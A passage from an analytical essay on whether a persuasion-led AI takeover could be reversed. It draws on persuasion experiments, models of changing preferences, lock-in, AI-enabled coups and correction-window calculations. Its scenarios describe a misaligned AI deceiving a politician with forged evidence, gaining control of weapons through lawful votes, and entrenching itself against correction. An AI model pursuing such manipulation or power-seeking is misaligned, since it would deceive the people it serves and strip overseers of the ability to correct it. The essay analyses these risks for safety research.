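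Whether people would use these procedures depends partly on how long the effects of AI persuasion last. Researchers have studied this by asking people their opinions before and after a conversation with an AI, and again weeks or months later.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with UK adults about 707 political issues, in more than 91,000 conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. When they contacted participants in one of the experiments again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which a chatbot argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot moved support by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of the shift remained after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade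 voters*, a commentary in *Nature* by Vargiu and Nai (2025).

Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction was still present two months later. The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In September 2026 they asked 2,782 of their participants about the same issues again, after a median of ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

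| Study | Participants | Delay | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | UK adults who talked to GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, as reported by Vargiu and Nai | More than 2,300 people in the US at the start | 1 month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 2,782 people in the follow-up | 5–10 months | 14% |

The studies used different models and topics, so their figures don't form a single curve of how the effect fades over time. But in all of them, most of the effect of one conversation disappeared within months. Someone who thinks persuasion-led takeovers are easy to reverse could take this as evidence that people would drift back to their old views if left alone.

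### Why the fading may not help

In these experiments, participants talked to the AI briefly and then went back to their usual news, friends and arguments, some of which probably pulled them back towards their earlier opinions. After a takeover, an AI could talk to people every day and influence much of what they heard in between.

Suppose a conversation moves someone by 10 points, and 40% of the shift is left after a month. If the shift fades at a constant rate and the AI never talks to them again, almost nothing remains after five months. Now suppose they talk every week, and each later conversation adds only 3 points because the easy gains have gone. About 81% of the accumulated shift survives from one week to the next, so its level just after each conversation settles at:

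3 ÷ (1 − 0.81) ≈ 16 points

The shift falls to about 13 points before the next conversation and then rises again, for as long as the conversations continue. The starting values are illustrative, although the 40% is close to the one-month results. Under these assumptions, weekly conversations would maintain a larger shift than the first one produced.

Nobody knows whether people respond like this, and Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research. People might get bored or suspicious, and later conversations might achieve nothing. It is also hard to get someone to discuss politics with a chatbot for fifteen minutes outside a paid study, but an AI that advises people at work already has their attention. The one-conversation results can't rule out lasting influence of this kind, because they measure what happens after the persuader has stopped.

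Current AI systems are more persuasive than people with a great deal of practice. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with ordinary members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters included four world champions, who prepared for hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. Among people who initially opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

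Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Such limits might be a defence, but they would be hard to impose on an AI that had already taken power.

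The same experiments give some reason to worry that persuasion could damage people's knowledge. The number of factual claims an AI or a person made predicted their persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell when a partner's claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. In the 2025 study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A persuasion-led takeover could leave libraries and scientists unharmed and still lead people to believe many claims that they can't easily check.

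False beliefs are not necessarily permanent, though. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI could talk people into conspiracy theories and that later corrections reversed the effect. Large changes of belief were also more common when the AI argued people out of conspiracy theories than when it argued them into them. These results are encouraging for recovery, but in the experiment the researchers supplied the corrections. After a takeover, the corrections would have to come from someone whom people still trusted and whom the AI could not silence. Telling the model to be accurate also made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but a misaligned AI might ignore such an instruction.

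### From changed minds to control

Lasting changes of opinion would not by themselves give an AI political power, because it also needs people to act, for example by signing an order, dismissing an official or handing over a password. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people. AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that its effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated. Supplying information changed people's attitudes, but the researchers found no evidence that it led people to act.

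The 2026 comparison with human persuaders also tested behaviour, by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. Both results concern small, easy acts, so they don't show that people would also help an AI take over a ministry.

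However, an AI may need to persuade only a few people in the right jobs, as in the scenario of the politician and her AI adviser, rather than a whole population. Those people don't need to stay persuaded either. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect on giving, but the charity still had the money from the first time. Similarly, a minister who doubts her decision a year later has already dismissed her most experienced adviser, and the successor may owe the job to the AI. A persuaded government can sign a contract, disband an agency or give an AI access to weapons, and each of these can outlast the belief that led to it.

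Decisions like these can turn persuasion into another kind of control. If officials let the AI run the electricity grid, people who later change their minds face the same problem as the victims of a cyber-led takeover, except that the AI has legal permission to run it. Votes alone might then not be enough to reverse the takeover.

Trust between people may protect them better than scepticism about AI. Persuaders and participants in the 2026 experiments were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's advantage over human persuaders might not extend to those the audience already knows and trusts. If so, an AI would have a reason to start by separating a politician from their longest-serving adviser. Restoring control after that would mean repairing relationships like this as well as filling offices.

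### Damage to values

These experiments measured opinions about policies, candidates and conspiracy theories, but did not measure values directly. Such opinions can change while a person's values stay the same. Someone who believes that hospitals should serve the sick first might be talked into supporting a bad health policy. If the policy fails, they can still reject it by that standard. An AI that persuaded them to care less about the sick would do more serious damage, because the policy's failure might no longer bother them.

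A 13-point shift on a UK policy question doesn't show that AI could do this, because adults' values may be much harder to change than their opinions. But an AI in power would have more than one conversation, and it could also influence people who haven't formed their values yet. The evidence on whether persuasion fades comes from people who had earlier views to drift back to, and if an AI ran the schools for thirty years, many young adults would have none.

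Values are also restored differently from the other things on the list. Engineers can test whether a water system works, and historians can check a record against other copies. But people mostly recover values from others who still hold them, or from books and traditions that people still take seriously. If the AI has persuaded only a ruling group, the rest of the population can supply both. If it has persuaded almost everyone, there may be nobody left to learn from, and the persuaded may not want to learn.

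### How premise 1 fares

Judged by loss of life, premise 1 (that people are more likely to undo power won by persuasion) is right when persuasion is compared with weapons, and usually right when it is compared with cyber attack. Persuasion also does the least harm to infrastructure. The comparison is less clear for knowledge, since an attack with weapons can destroy expertise that takes centuries to regain, while persuasion leaves the expertise in place but makes people worse at telling who has it.

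At first, control of institutions is also easier to recover after persuasion than after cyber attack or the use of weapons, because the ordinary ways of removing leaders still exist. This advantage shrinks as those leaders hand systems and weapons to the AI. Persuasion probably does the most lasting damage to values, but this judgement has the least direct evidence behind it.

Persuasion therefore does better on most of the list, but counting items is a bad way to estimate the recovery probability, because full recovery needs all of them. Suppose that after a cyber-led takeover the chances of restoring lives, infrastructure, knowledge, institutions and values well enough are 90%, 80%, 95%, 30% and 95%, each assuming success with the ones before it. (For lives, this means that enough people survive to regain a comparable future.) The recovery probability is their product, about 20%. If the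 figures for persuasion are 100%, 100%, 90%, 50% and 40%, the product is slightly lower, at 18%, even though persuasion does better on lives, infrastructure and institutions. If the chance of restoring values were 80% instead, the product would be 36%, and premise 1 would be true by a wide margin.

These numbers are invented, and different ones could support either side. Premise 1 is secure when persuasion is compared with a weapons attack that kills everyone, because any chance of recovery is better than none. It is much less secure when the comparison is with a weapons attack that leaves millions of free survivors, or a cyber attack that disables systems without capturing them, because in both cases the attacker is gone and people still want to restore the world they had.

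## Whether persuaded people would want to reverse the outcome

People who lose a city or a power grid to an attacker usually want it back, but after a persuasion-led takeover many people may not want to reverse the outcome, even if every court, vote and off switch they would need still works. This is the main objection to premise 1, and it applies even if persuasion does no physical damage.

### How persuasion can prevent its own correction

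To reverse a takeover, enough people have to notice that something is wrong, want to remove the AI, and be able to act together. Weapons and cyber attacks mainly damage the ability to act. Persuasion can leave that ability intact and still stop people from noticing the problem or wanting to fix it. An AI that has convinced people that its advice is sound and that life under it is good doesn't need to stop them from voting it out. Its rule might last for centuries because nobody tries to end it, even if people could do so quickly.

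It is easier to correct people's failure to notice what happened than their unwillingness to reverse it. Someone who supports the AI because of a forged report may turn against it on learning of the forgery, but no such discovery is left to change the mind of someone who already knows how the AI came to power and approves.

The objection also weakens the everyday examples behind premise 1. Voters throw out governments and believers leave sects, but those governments and sects had only ordinary powers of persuasion. The recovery probability concerns takeovers that have already succeeded, and an AI whose influence people could easily shake off would seldom get that far. (This matters less if the AI only had to be convincing briefly, for example to win one vote.)

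*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) points out that an AI doesn't have to convince people permanently if they trust it above other sources and return to it before the effect wears off. Barnes describes a demanding test of this. Someone learns that they are about to talk to an AI that may lie and can fake videos, and then talks to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if there is about a 50% chance that, for the next few days, they would rather get information from it than from anyone else. Barnes gave a 15% chance that this would become possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and called such numbers "very made-up". That forecast was about which ability would come first, and an AI capable of a persuasion-led takeover would probably have both.

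Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied this objection to values in his reply to Kokotajlo's essay on persuasion tools. He suggested treating changes in values as "potentially irreversible", since future people "would have no interest in reversing them". He didn't think this was special to AI, because any change in how people debate and learn can alter which values spread most easily. Persuasive AI is one such change, though perhaps an unusually sharp one. If he is right, a change in values can last without a regime to enforce it.

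### Who might still object

One reply is that persuasion rarely wins over everyone. Barnes argues that evolution should have left untrusted strangers few easy ways to change how someone acts, because our ancestors were under pressure to avoid being manipulated. Political loyalties are also fairly stable, with about 5% of Americans switching between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. People profess some beliefs mainly to show which group they belong to, and Barnes thinks these beliefs are probably easier to change. A population that looks unanimous may therefore include many who would abandon the AI once it was safe to do so. Countries the AI had not reached could shelter dissenters and show others that people can live differently.

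But dissenters would also need the power to reverse the outcome. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the heads of AI companies would be the first and most obvious targets, and easier to persuade than most people because they tend to expect AI to go well and to favour what they helped create. If an AI ruled a country through a few such people, millions might object but have no way to remove it. A foreign government might sympathise but still refuse to confront a nuclear-armed state.

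The evolutionary argument is also mostly about short encounters with strangers. Barnes thinks that friends and partners probably influence people much more than strangers do, and that an AI companion could affect someone's opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated spouse. Few people would be as wary of an assistant they had relied on for years as they would be of a stranger.

Evidence can also contradict false beliefs. Kokotajlo noted in his exchange with Christiano that beliefs get feedback from reality more easily than values do, though he added that plenty of false beliefs are attractive anyway. Some claims that would help an AI keep power are also hard to test, such as the claim that its opponents would have started a war.

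Christiano doubted that persuasion could spread values as strange as a love of paperclips, because they would have to compete with more normal human values, which people find much easier to adopt. If so, an AI with strange goals would have to rule through people who didn't share them, and who might turn against it once they saw what it was doing. Kokotajlo replied that technology might change faster than ideas can adapt to it, so the values that spread best in future may not resemble today's. He also saw no reason to expect values that spread well to be good. And rather than needing people to love paperclips, an AI could promote the much more appealing idea that they should trust an adviser who is nearly always right.

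Rival AI systems might expose a persuasive AI's false claims, but only to people willing to listen. Barnes expects that fear of manipulation by another AI will give people a reason to shut themselves and their children off from anything that contradicts their ideology. In an extreme case, the result could be isolated groups that can hardly cooperate, or stable authoritarianism. The fear would be reasonable, because someone who can't tell which AI is honest takes a similar risk by reading either one's arguments.

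These replies suggest that an AI is unlikely to convince everyone, at least at first. They don't show whether the people it didn't convince would have enough power to remove it.

### Good reasons, manipulation and sour grapes

If nearly everyone approves of the AI's rule, it is less obvious that anything needs correcting. The values people held before the takeover are not enough to judge the outcome, because those values may have been wrong. Many societies once accepted slavery, and the fact that abolitionists changed people's minds is no reason to change them back. Whether the outcome needs correcting depends largely on how the AI changed people's minds.

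An AI persuades with good reasons if it offers facts and arguments that people can check and would still find convincing if they knew why the AI had chosen them. It manipulates people if it bypasses their judgement, for example by deceiving them or playing on their fears. Real persuasion often mixes the two. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that there may be no clear line between them, for instance when someone selects facts to support a case. The AI adviser that turned a politician against her longest-serving colleague used forged evidence, but it might have succeeded by carefully selecting from his real mistakes.

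People can also come to accept a situation without anyone persuading them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. The title refers to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from deliberately training oneself to want less, because the fox doesn't choose to change his mind and may not realise that he has.

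Adaptive preferences could form after any takeover that lasts. People whose grandparents lost control to a hacker or an army of drones might prefer the only life they have known, so the wish to reverse a takeover could fade on every route. Persuasion's disadvantage would then be greatest in the early years, before people on the other routes had adapted. Adaptive preferences may be easier to undo than preferences created by persuasion, though. The fox might like grapes again if someone brought a ladder, but he wouldn't use it if an AI had convinced him that the grapes were poisonous.

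Adaptation isn't always a defect. Someone who loses their hearing and comes to care more about painting has adapted, and it would be odd to call their new preference a mistake. The philosopher Donald Bruckner published a defence of adaptive preferences in 2009. So people's adaptation to an AI's rule doesn't by itself show that their approval is worthless.

### Earlier and later preferences

The choice between earlier and later preferences can be made precise. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, start from the standard model of how an AI makes decisions, in which one fixed reward function scores every action. They replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind a person might be in. Their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

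- S, the possible situations in the outside world
- Θ, the person's possible states of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions
- A, the actions open to the AI
- T, the probability that an action in a given situation and state of mind leads to each new situation and state of mind
- R<sub>θ</sub>, the score that the person would give each step when in state of mind θ

A case is "normatively ambiguous" if no single plan of action is best according to every state of mind that the person could reach.

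In one of their examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or it can leave him alone, which keeps or restores his ordinary outlook. Ordinary Bob gives 10 points to each period in which the AI leaves him alone and −100 to each period in which it shows him conspiracies. Converted Bob gives −100 and 100. If Bob starts out ordinary and there are two periods, the totals are:

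| Whose preferences count | AI leaves Bob alone | AI shows him conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob's, for both periods | 20 | −200 |
| Converted Bob's, for both periods | −200 | 200 |
| Bob's at the start of each period | 20 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end, for both periods | 20 | 200 |

Judging the outcome by Bob's final preferences makes converting him look best, because the AI's choice also determines what those preferences will be. An opinion poll taken after a persuasion-led takeover would have the same flaw.

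Counting Bob's preferences at the start of each period seems fairer. Over two periods, this method favours leaving him alone, but over three, leaving him alone scores 30 and converting him scores 100, because he objects only once and approves from then on. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people who have two possible states of mind and cannot return from the second to the first. If such a person could be more satisfied on average after the change than they ever could have been without it, the method always favours the change over a long enough time. It therefore tends to favour a persuader that stays in power. It also assumes that the original Bob's −100 is comparable with the converted Bob's 100, which Carroll and colleagues note is contested.

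Bob's initial preferences depend on which moment is treated as the starting point, which makes them a less safe standard than they appear. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI should, by this standard, keep him that way and convert him back if he ever changes his mind. Asking him again later may not help, because he may say he wants to stay as he is. Children born under an AI's rule might have no earlier outlook to use as the standard.

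Carroll and colleagues also consider the preferences people would have had if the AI had done nothing. This standard can be applied to later generations, but it leaves no room for AI to help people improve their values beyond where they would have ended up anyway. It would also be very hard to use after a worldwide takeover, because no unaffected society would be left for comparison.

A stricter rule would allow influence only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction, whatever state of mind they could end up in. Under this rule the AI would have to leave Bob alone, which protects him from it, but the rule would also block many changes that people are later glad of.

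We can't tell from the scores alone which standard is right. Carroll and colleagues give the same scores to another example, in which an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge Diana to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges, but once she has more energy she does, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would side with ordinary Bob against converted Bob, but with energetic Diana against tired Diana. The two cases are mathematically identical, so the reason for treating them differently has to come from something the model leaves out, such as whether the AI deceived anyone. One way to deal with deception, which Carroll and colleagues mention, is to score outcomes as people would if their beliefs were correct.

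Another approach is to treat a future guided by changed values as partly valuable, as Christiano did when he compared preventing a drift in human values with preventing extinction after a drift. If a future guided by ideal values is worth 100, one guided by drifted values is worth d, and extinction is worth 0, then preventing the drift gains 100 − d and preventing extinction after it gains d. Someone who cares equally about both must put d at 50. Given moral uncertainty, Christiano found it "very hard to justify" caring ten times as much about preventing the drift. That ratio would put d at about 9.

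In the formula for expected loss, d would replace U, the value of an unrecovered future. If d is 50, a persuasion-led takeover can't destroy more than half of the future's value, even if nobody ever wants to reverse it. But Christiano was discussing changes in human values generally, and a misaligned AI might promote values worth much less.

### Three persuaded populations

**Everyone accepts the AI's rule because of true arguments.** Suppose an AI openly argues that it should govern, and everyone checks the argument and agrees. Something like this might suit an AI with unusual values. *partial value takeover without world takeover*, an EA Forum post, suggests that such an AI might do better by promoting its values openly, through writing and videos, than by betting everything on a small chance of total control. If everyone agrees, the chance of correction is close to zero, but it isn't clear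 that anything needs correcting. The result may go against people's earlier preferences, but they changed their minds for reasons they can defend.

True arguments can still mislead by leaving things out, so people should also have heard the strongest case against the AI. Even if they agree to its rule now, that agreement doesn't extend to whatever it does later, when it may no longer need to argue honestly.

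If everyone accepts the outcome because of a deception, they have plainly been wronged. Their values haven't changed, so they would agree if they learned the truth. In an experiment, later corrections reversed conspiracy beliefs that an AI had induced, which gives some reason for hope.

Correction would probably become less likely over time. After sixty years, most of the people the AI deceived would be dead. Their grandchildren might learn the truth and still not want to reverse the outcome, much as people today can feel loyal to states that began with a conquest.

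**The AI has convinced 60%, and the other 40% oppose it but lose every vote.** Many people here notice the problem and want to fix it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could also describe a group's combined preferences. With Bob's scores, continuing the AI's influence would average 60% × 100 + 40% × −100 = 20 points per person in each period, and stopping it would average 60% × −100 + 40% × 10 = −56. The combined preferences therefore favour continuing the influence, even though, before the AI persuaded anyone, everyone would have preferred to be left alone.

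Whether the minority should accept this result depends on how the AI won its majority. If it persuaded people fairly, the 40% have lost an ordinary democratic argument, although the majority must still respect their rights. If it deceived them, the vote doesn't show that the majority agreed to what is actually happening.

To win a vote, the opponents would have to change the minds of just over one in six of the AI's supporters. If 5% of the population switched sides every six years, as in the American figures, and everyone who switched joined the opposition, the two sides would be level after twelve years. In practice some would switch the other way, and the AI would still be persuading people. The opponents' chances therefore depend on whether they can keep speaking, publishing and teaching their children.

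The hardest case for premise 1 would be a population whose values an AI had changed through manipulation without leaving any false beliefs to correct. These people could learn exactly how the AI had changed their values and still not mind.

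## How long correction stays possible before lock-in

The **correction window** is the time between an AI takeover and **lock-in**, a state in which values or institutions have become nearly impossible to change for a very long time. Someone will probably challenge the AI eventually, because deceptions come to light, allies quarrel, and people who approve of its rule may have grandchildren who don't, but by then a challenge may have no chance of success.

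Calling a change "nearly impossible" is ambiguous, because people may be unable to make it or may just be certain not to. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in by predictability. A feature of the future becomes locked in when its long-run form goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. The researchers avoid defining lock-in by what people are able to change, because that is hard to apply to beings created to dislike the change. By their definition, a population is locked in if it could vote an AI out at every election but almost certainly never will.

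### Goals that never change

Their paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that with AGI, an institution could pursue almost any goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

The institution would first have to store the goal without errors. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted, keeping three copies and going by the majority reduces the chance of error to about 0.03%, and keeping five reduces it to about 0.001%. A fire could destroy several copies at once, so the institution would keep them in different parts of the world.

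An institution would also have to apply its goal to situations its founders never imagined. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never saw. But an institution with AGI could store a whole mind that understood the goal and consult it whenever a hard case came up. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

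An AI that keeps learning might slowly change its goals, as people do. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies. The institution could often reset its AI systems to a tested state and have fresh copies check the experienced ones. For important decisions, it could brief many copies in different ways and take a majority vote. An institution that was very worried about drift could even ban the lines of thought that might cause it, but this would halt progress in philosophy.

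Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. Loyal AI systems could do every job it depended on, and at the extreme a separate one could watch each person all day. In 2022, renting chips with probably at least as much computing power as a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a dominant institution would need to watch people that closely.

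They claim only that all this is feasible, and are less sure about keeping AI systems faithful to a goal than about storing the goal or defending the institution. They also assume that someone has learned to align AI of roughly human ability, and don't discuss whether such institutions could exist after a misaligned AI takes over. That AI would face its own alignment problem, since it would want later systems to share its goals. But it could start by running exact copies of itself, which no human ruler has been able to do.

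Lock-in might not require force. MacAskill thinks most of the population in a dictatorship after AGI would probably support the regime, because most new beings would be AI systems designed to support it. A ruler who was certain of everyone's loyalty would not need to watch them. MacAskill also expects people will eventually be able to edit their own preferences. Someone might edit themselves to obey a religious teacher and to keep wanting to obey. If an AI adviser could persuade people to make an edit like that, one conversation could have a permanent effect.

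### Rulers who no longer need people

An AI might be able to do without human help long before anyone could build an institution to last a million years. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, begins by observing that even dictators rely on other people. They need soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their orders, and any of these people can refuse. Davidson and colleagues think this is why mature democracies rarely have military coups, since soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

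If AI could replace soldiers and officials, their refusal to cooperate would no longer be a check on power. A head of state might insist that military robots obey them personally, or the head of an AI company might build in a secret loyalty that each generation of AI passed on to the next. Plotters wouldn't need to control a whole army, since some past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions because the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. After the coup, strikes would have little effect because AI could do the strikers' work, and the new ruler could also replace the allies who had helped them win.

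The report is mostly about people who use AI to seize power, but a persuasion-led takeover could follow a similar course. In one of its scenarios, a popular president orders the deployment of AI systems throughout the executive branch and requires them to put presidential directives first. The press objects and officials resign, but the courts allow it, and the systems replace the staff. Suppose the president is following the advice of a misaligned AI, and the new systems secretly share its goals. Before the order, officials who distrusted the adviser could have leaked documents or refused to cooperate. A year later, even the president might regret the order and find that the only staff left to carry out new instructions were AI systems working for the adviser.

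Some of the safeguards Davidson and colleagues propose would keep correction possible for longer. For example, governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. A leader persuaded by an AI might also remove them, sincerely believing they were a waste of money.

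### Losing influence without a coup

People might also become unnecessary without anyone plotting it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without people. Voters and consumers steer these systems deliberately, but the systems' dependence on human work may matter more, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

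In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of demand. If AI did most of the work, households would lose their main source of income, and with it much of their influence over what the economy produces. Governments would also need their citizens less. They now depend on citizens for taxes, administration and military service, which gives governments a reason to educate people and share power. States funded by oil already have less reason to do so, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of states funded by AI profits.

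Attempts by a healthy part of society to correct the others can backfire. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying for rules that let them replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues call people's resulting loss of influence "effectively irreversible" and say no one has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

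This process doesn't require any AI to seek power, so it isn't a persuasion-led takeover, but it could shorten the correction window after one. The economy might grow quickly and public services might improve, which would seem to prove that people were right to trust the AI. Meanwhile, strikes and tax revolts would gradually stop working.

### Decay, drift and resistance

History gives some reason to doubt that any regime could last this long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire fell after about a century. Finnveden and colleagues describe four things that have made states unstable and explain how each might disappear.

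| Past source of change | Why it might disappear |
|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | AI systems don't age, and medicine might stop people from ageing |
| New technology that favours new values | Inventions would eventually run out, and a dominant power could withstand the remaining ones |
| Rebellion | Loyal AI systems would replace the soldiers and police who might mutiny |

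Removing just one of these sources of change might not make lock-in much more likely. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that the succession of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues also cite, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if ageing were eliminated. The case for lock-in therefore depends on several changes happening together. MacAskill thinks they could. He also thinks that constant change in the past doesn't show that change will continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably but always comes to rest.

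The loss of foreign rivals may be the most doubtful of these changes. Caplan also argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. If an AI persuades one country and leaves others alone, its supporters can make the same comparison, and correction may stay possible for longer.

Values, including the AI's own, might also drift, but that wouldn't necessarily correct a takeover. An AI whose goals changed at random would have no particular reason to give power back, and its new goals could be worse. Finnveden and colleagues allow that institutions willing to think hard about philosophy might converge on similar values. That would be reassuring if those values were good, but it wouldn't help with an institution that had banned such thinking.

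People may also fight back. Jedlička (2026) complains in *Why do we need social singularity* that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that speeds up the loss of human influence but none that slows it. English textile workers known as Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. People have already gone on hunger strike against AI development, and writers have gone on strike over its use. The workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites. Countries also differ in their laws and welfare systems, so Jedlička expects their paths to diverge, and some to reverse.

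This criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss attempts to push back and explain why they might fail. But it is a good reason to expect resistance, especially early on. This reason is weaker once an AI has persuaded the people who would otherwise resist, or no longer needs their work. Jedlička himself notes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and he can imagine a powerful bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the technology and who defend it against its opponents.

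### Closing before anyone notices

It can become too late to correct course before most people know that anything needs correcting. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argued that the date that matters for planning is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. This could come years before an AI visibly rules. In one of his examples, it is already too late to prevent a takeover even though AI isn't yet very capable except at persuasion, because persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that no one can get governments or AI projects to take the danger seriously.

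The point of no return depends on who is trying to act and how. An opposition party might lose its last chance when voters stop believing anything it says, but generals could still remove the AI until they give it control of their weapons. Kokotajlo noted that influence might fade over several years rather than disappear in one day.

Suppose that an AI becomes a government's most trusted adviser in year 1. It gains control of police drones in year 4 and of the army's weapons in year 8, each time by a lawful vote. In year 10 it refuses an order, and the public realises that the AI is in charge. Ordinary politics could have removed it for most of the previous decade, but few people saw any reason to try. Anyone who dated the takeover to year 10 would overlook that period and conclude that there had never been a correction window.

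Rulers don't need permanent control at the start, either. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a world government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. As an illustration, suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power at each stage. After five stages, which take 310 years, it has a 59% chance of still being in power. If it faced a 10% risk every decade instead, its chance of lasting that long would be only 4%. If the risk per stage started at 10% and halved each time, it would have an 81% chance of lasting forever. The best time to remove such a government is therefore during its first ten years, when its power looks most temporary.

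### A race between correction and lock-in

A simple model treats the correction window as a race. While the window is open, correction happens at a constant yearly rate c and lock-in at a constant yearly rate k, and whichever comes first decides the outcome. The chance that correction wins is:

c ÷ (c + k)

If c is 10% and k is 5%, correction is twice as likely as lock-in at any moment, so it happens first 67% of the time. Persuasion may lower c, because people who approve of the AI won't try to remove it. If it cuts c to 2%, the chance that correction happens first falls to 29%.

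The window lasts 1 ÷ (c + k) years on average, or about 7 years in the first case and 14 in the second. The persuaded population has twice as long to act but is less than half as likely to do so in time, so a longer window does not always mean a better chance of correction.

The chance of correction depends only on the ratio of c to k, and persuasion might lower both. An AI that begins as an adviser has to acquire control of machines step by step, whereas an AI that wins power by hacking controls them from the start. If k were 1% for the persuaded population, its chance of correction would be back at 67%, even with c at 2%. So a defender of premise 1 (that power won by persuasion is more likely to be undone) can argue that the AI would be slow to make itself independent of the people it persuaded, without having to show that they would turn against it quickly.

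### When nobody knows the rates

In practice, nobody would know the correction rate, c. Suppose k is 5%, and c is equally likely to be 20%, because people soon see through the AI, or 1%, because hardly anyone objects. The chance of correction is 80% if c is 20% and about 17% if c is 1%, so the overall chance is the average of the two, about 48%. Averaging the rates first, to get 10.5%, would overstate the chance as 68%.

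Using the average rate overestimates the chance of correction because each increase in the rate adds less than the one before. Raising c from 10.5% to 20% adds 12 percentage points to the chance of correction, while lowering it from 10.5% to 1% subtracts 51. Someone who is unsure how persuaded people would behave should therefore be more pessimistic about correction than their average guess for c suggests.

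Waiting also provides evidence about c. Suppose ten years pass without correction or lock-in. The chance of going that long without a correction is 14% if c is 20%, and 90% if c is 1%. The probability that c is 20% therefore falls from 50% to 13%, since 14 ÷ (14 + 90) is about 0.13. (The lock-in rate is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect this result.) The chance that correction will eventually win falls with it, from 48% to 25%. In this example, a quiet decade means that the people are probably of the kind who hardly ever object, so it does not show that there is plenty of time.

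This calculation assumes that people can tell whether lock-in has happened. They may not be able to, as in Greaves' example of a dictatorship that is secretly permanent. If lock-in is invisible in the first case, where c is 10% and k is 5%, then after ten years without a correction there is a 54% chance that it has already happened and that campaigning, voting or plotting can no longer reverse it.

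### What the race leaves out

Real rates would change over time. The correction rate could keep falling, as in the earlier example where the AI's allies become less and less likely to lose elections, or it could rise if the AI governed badly. The lock-in rate might stay low for years and then jump once robots could maintain power stations.

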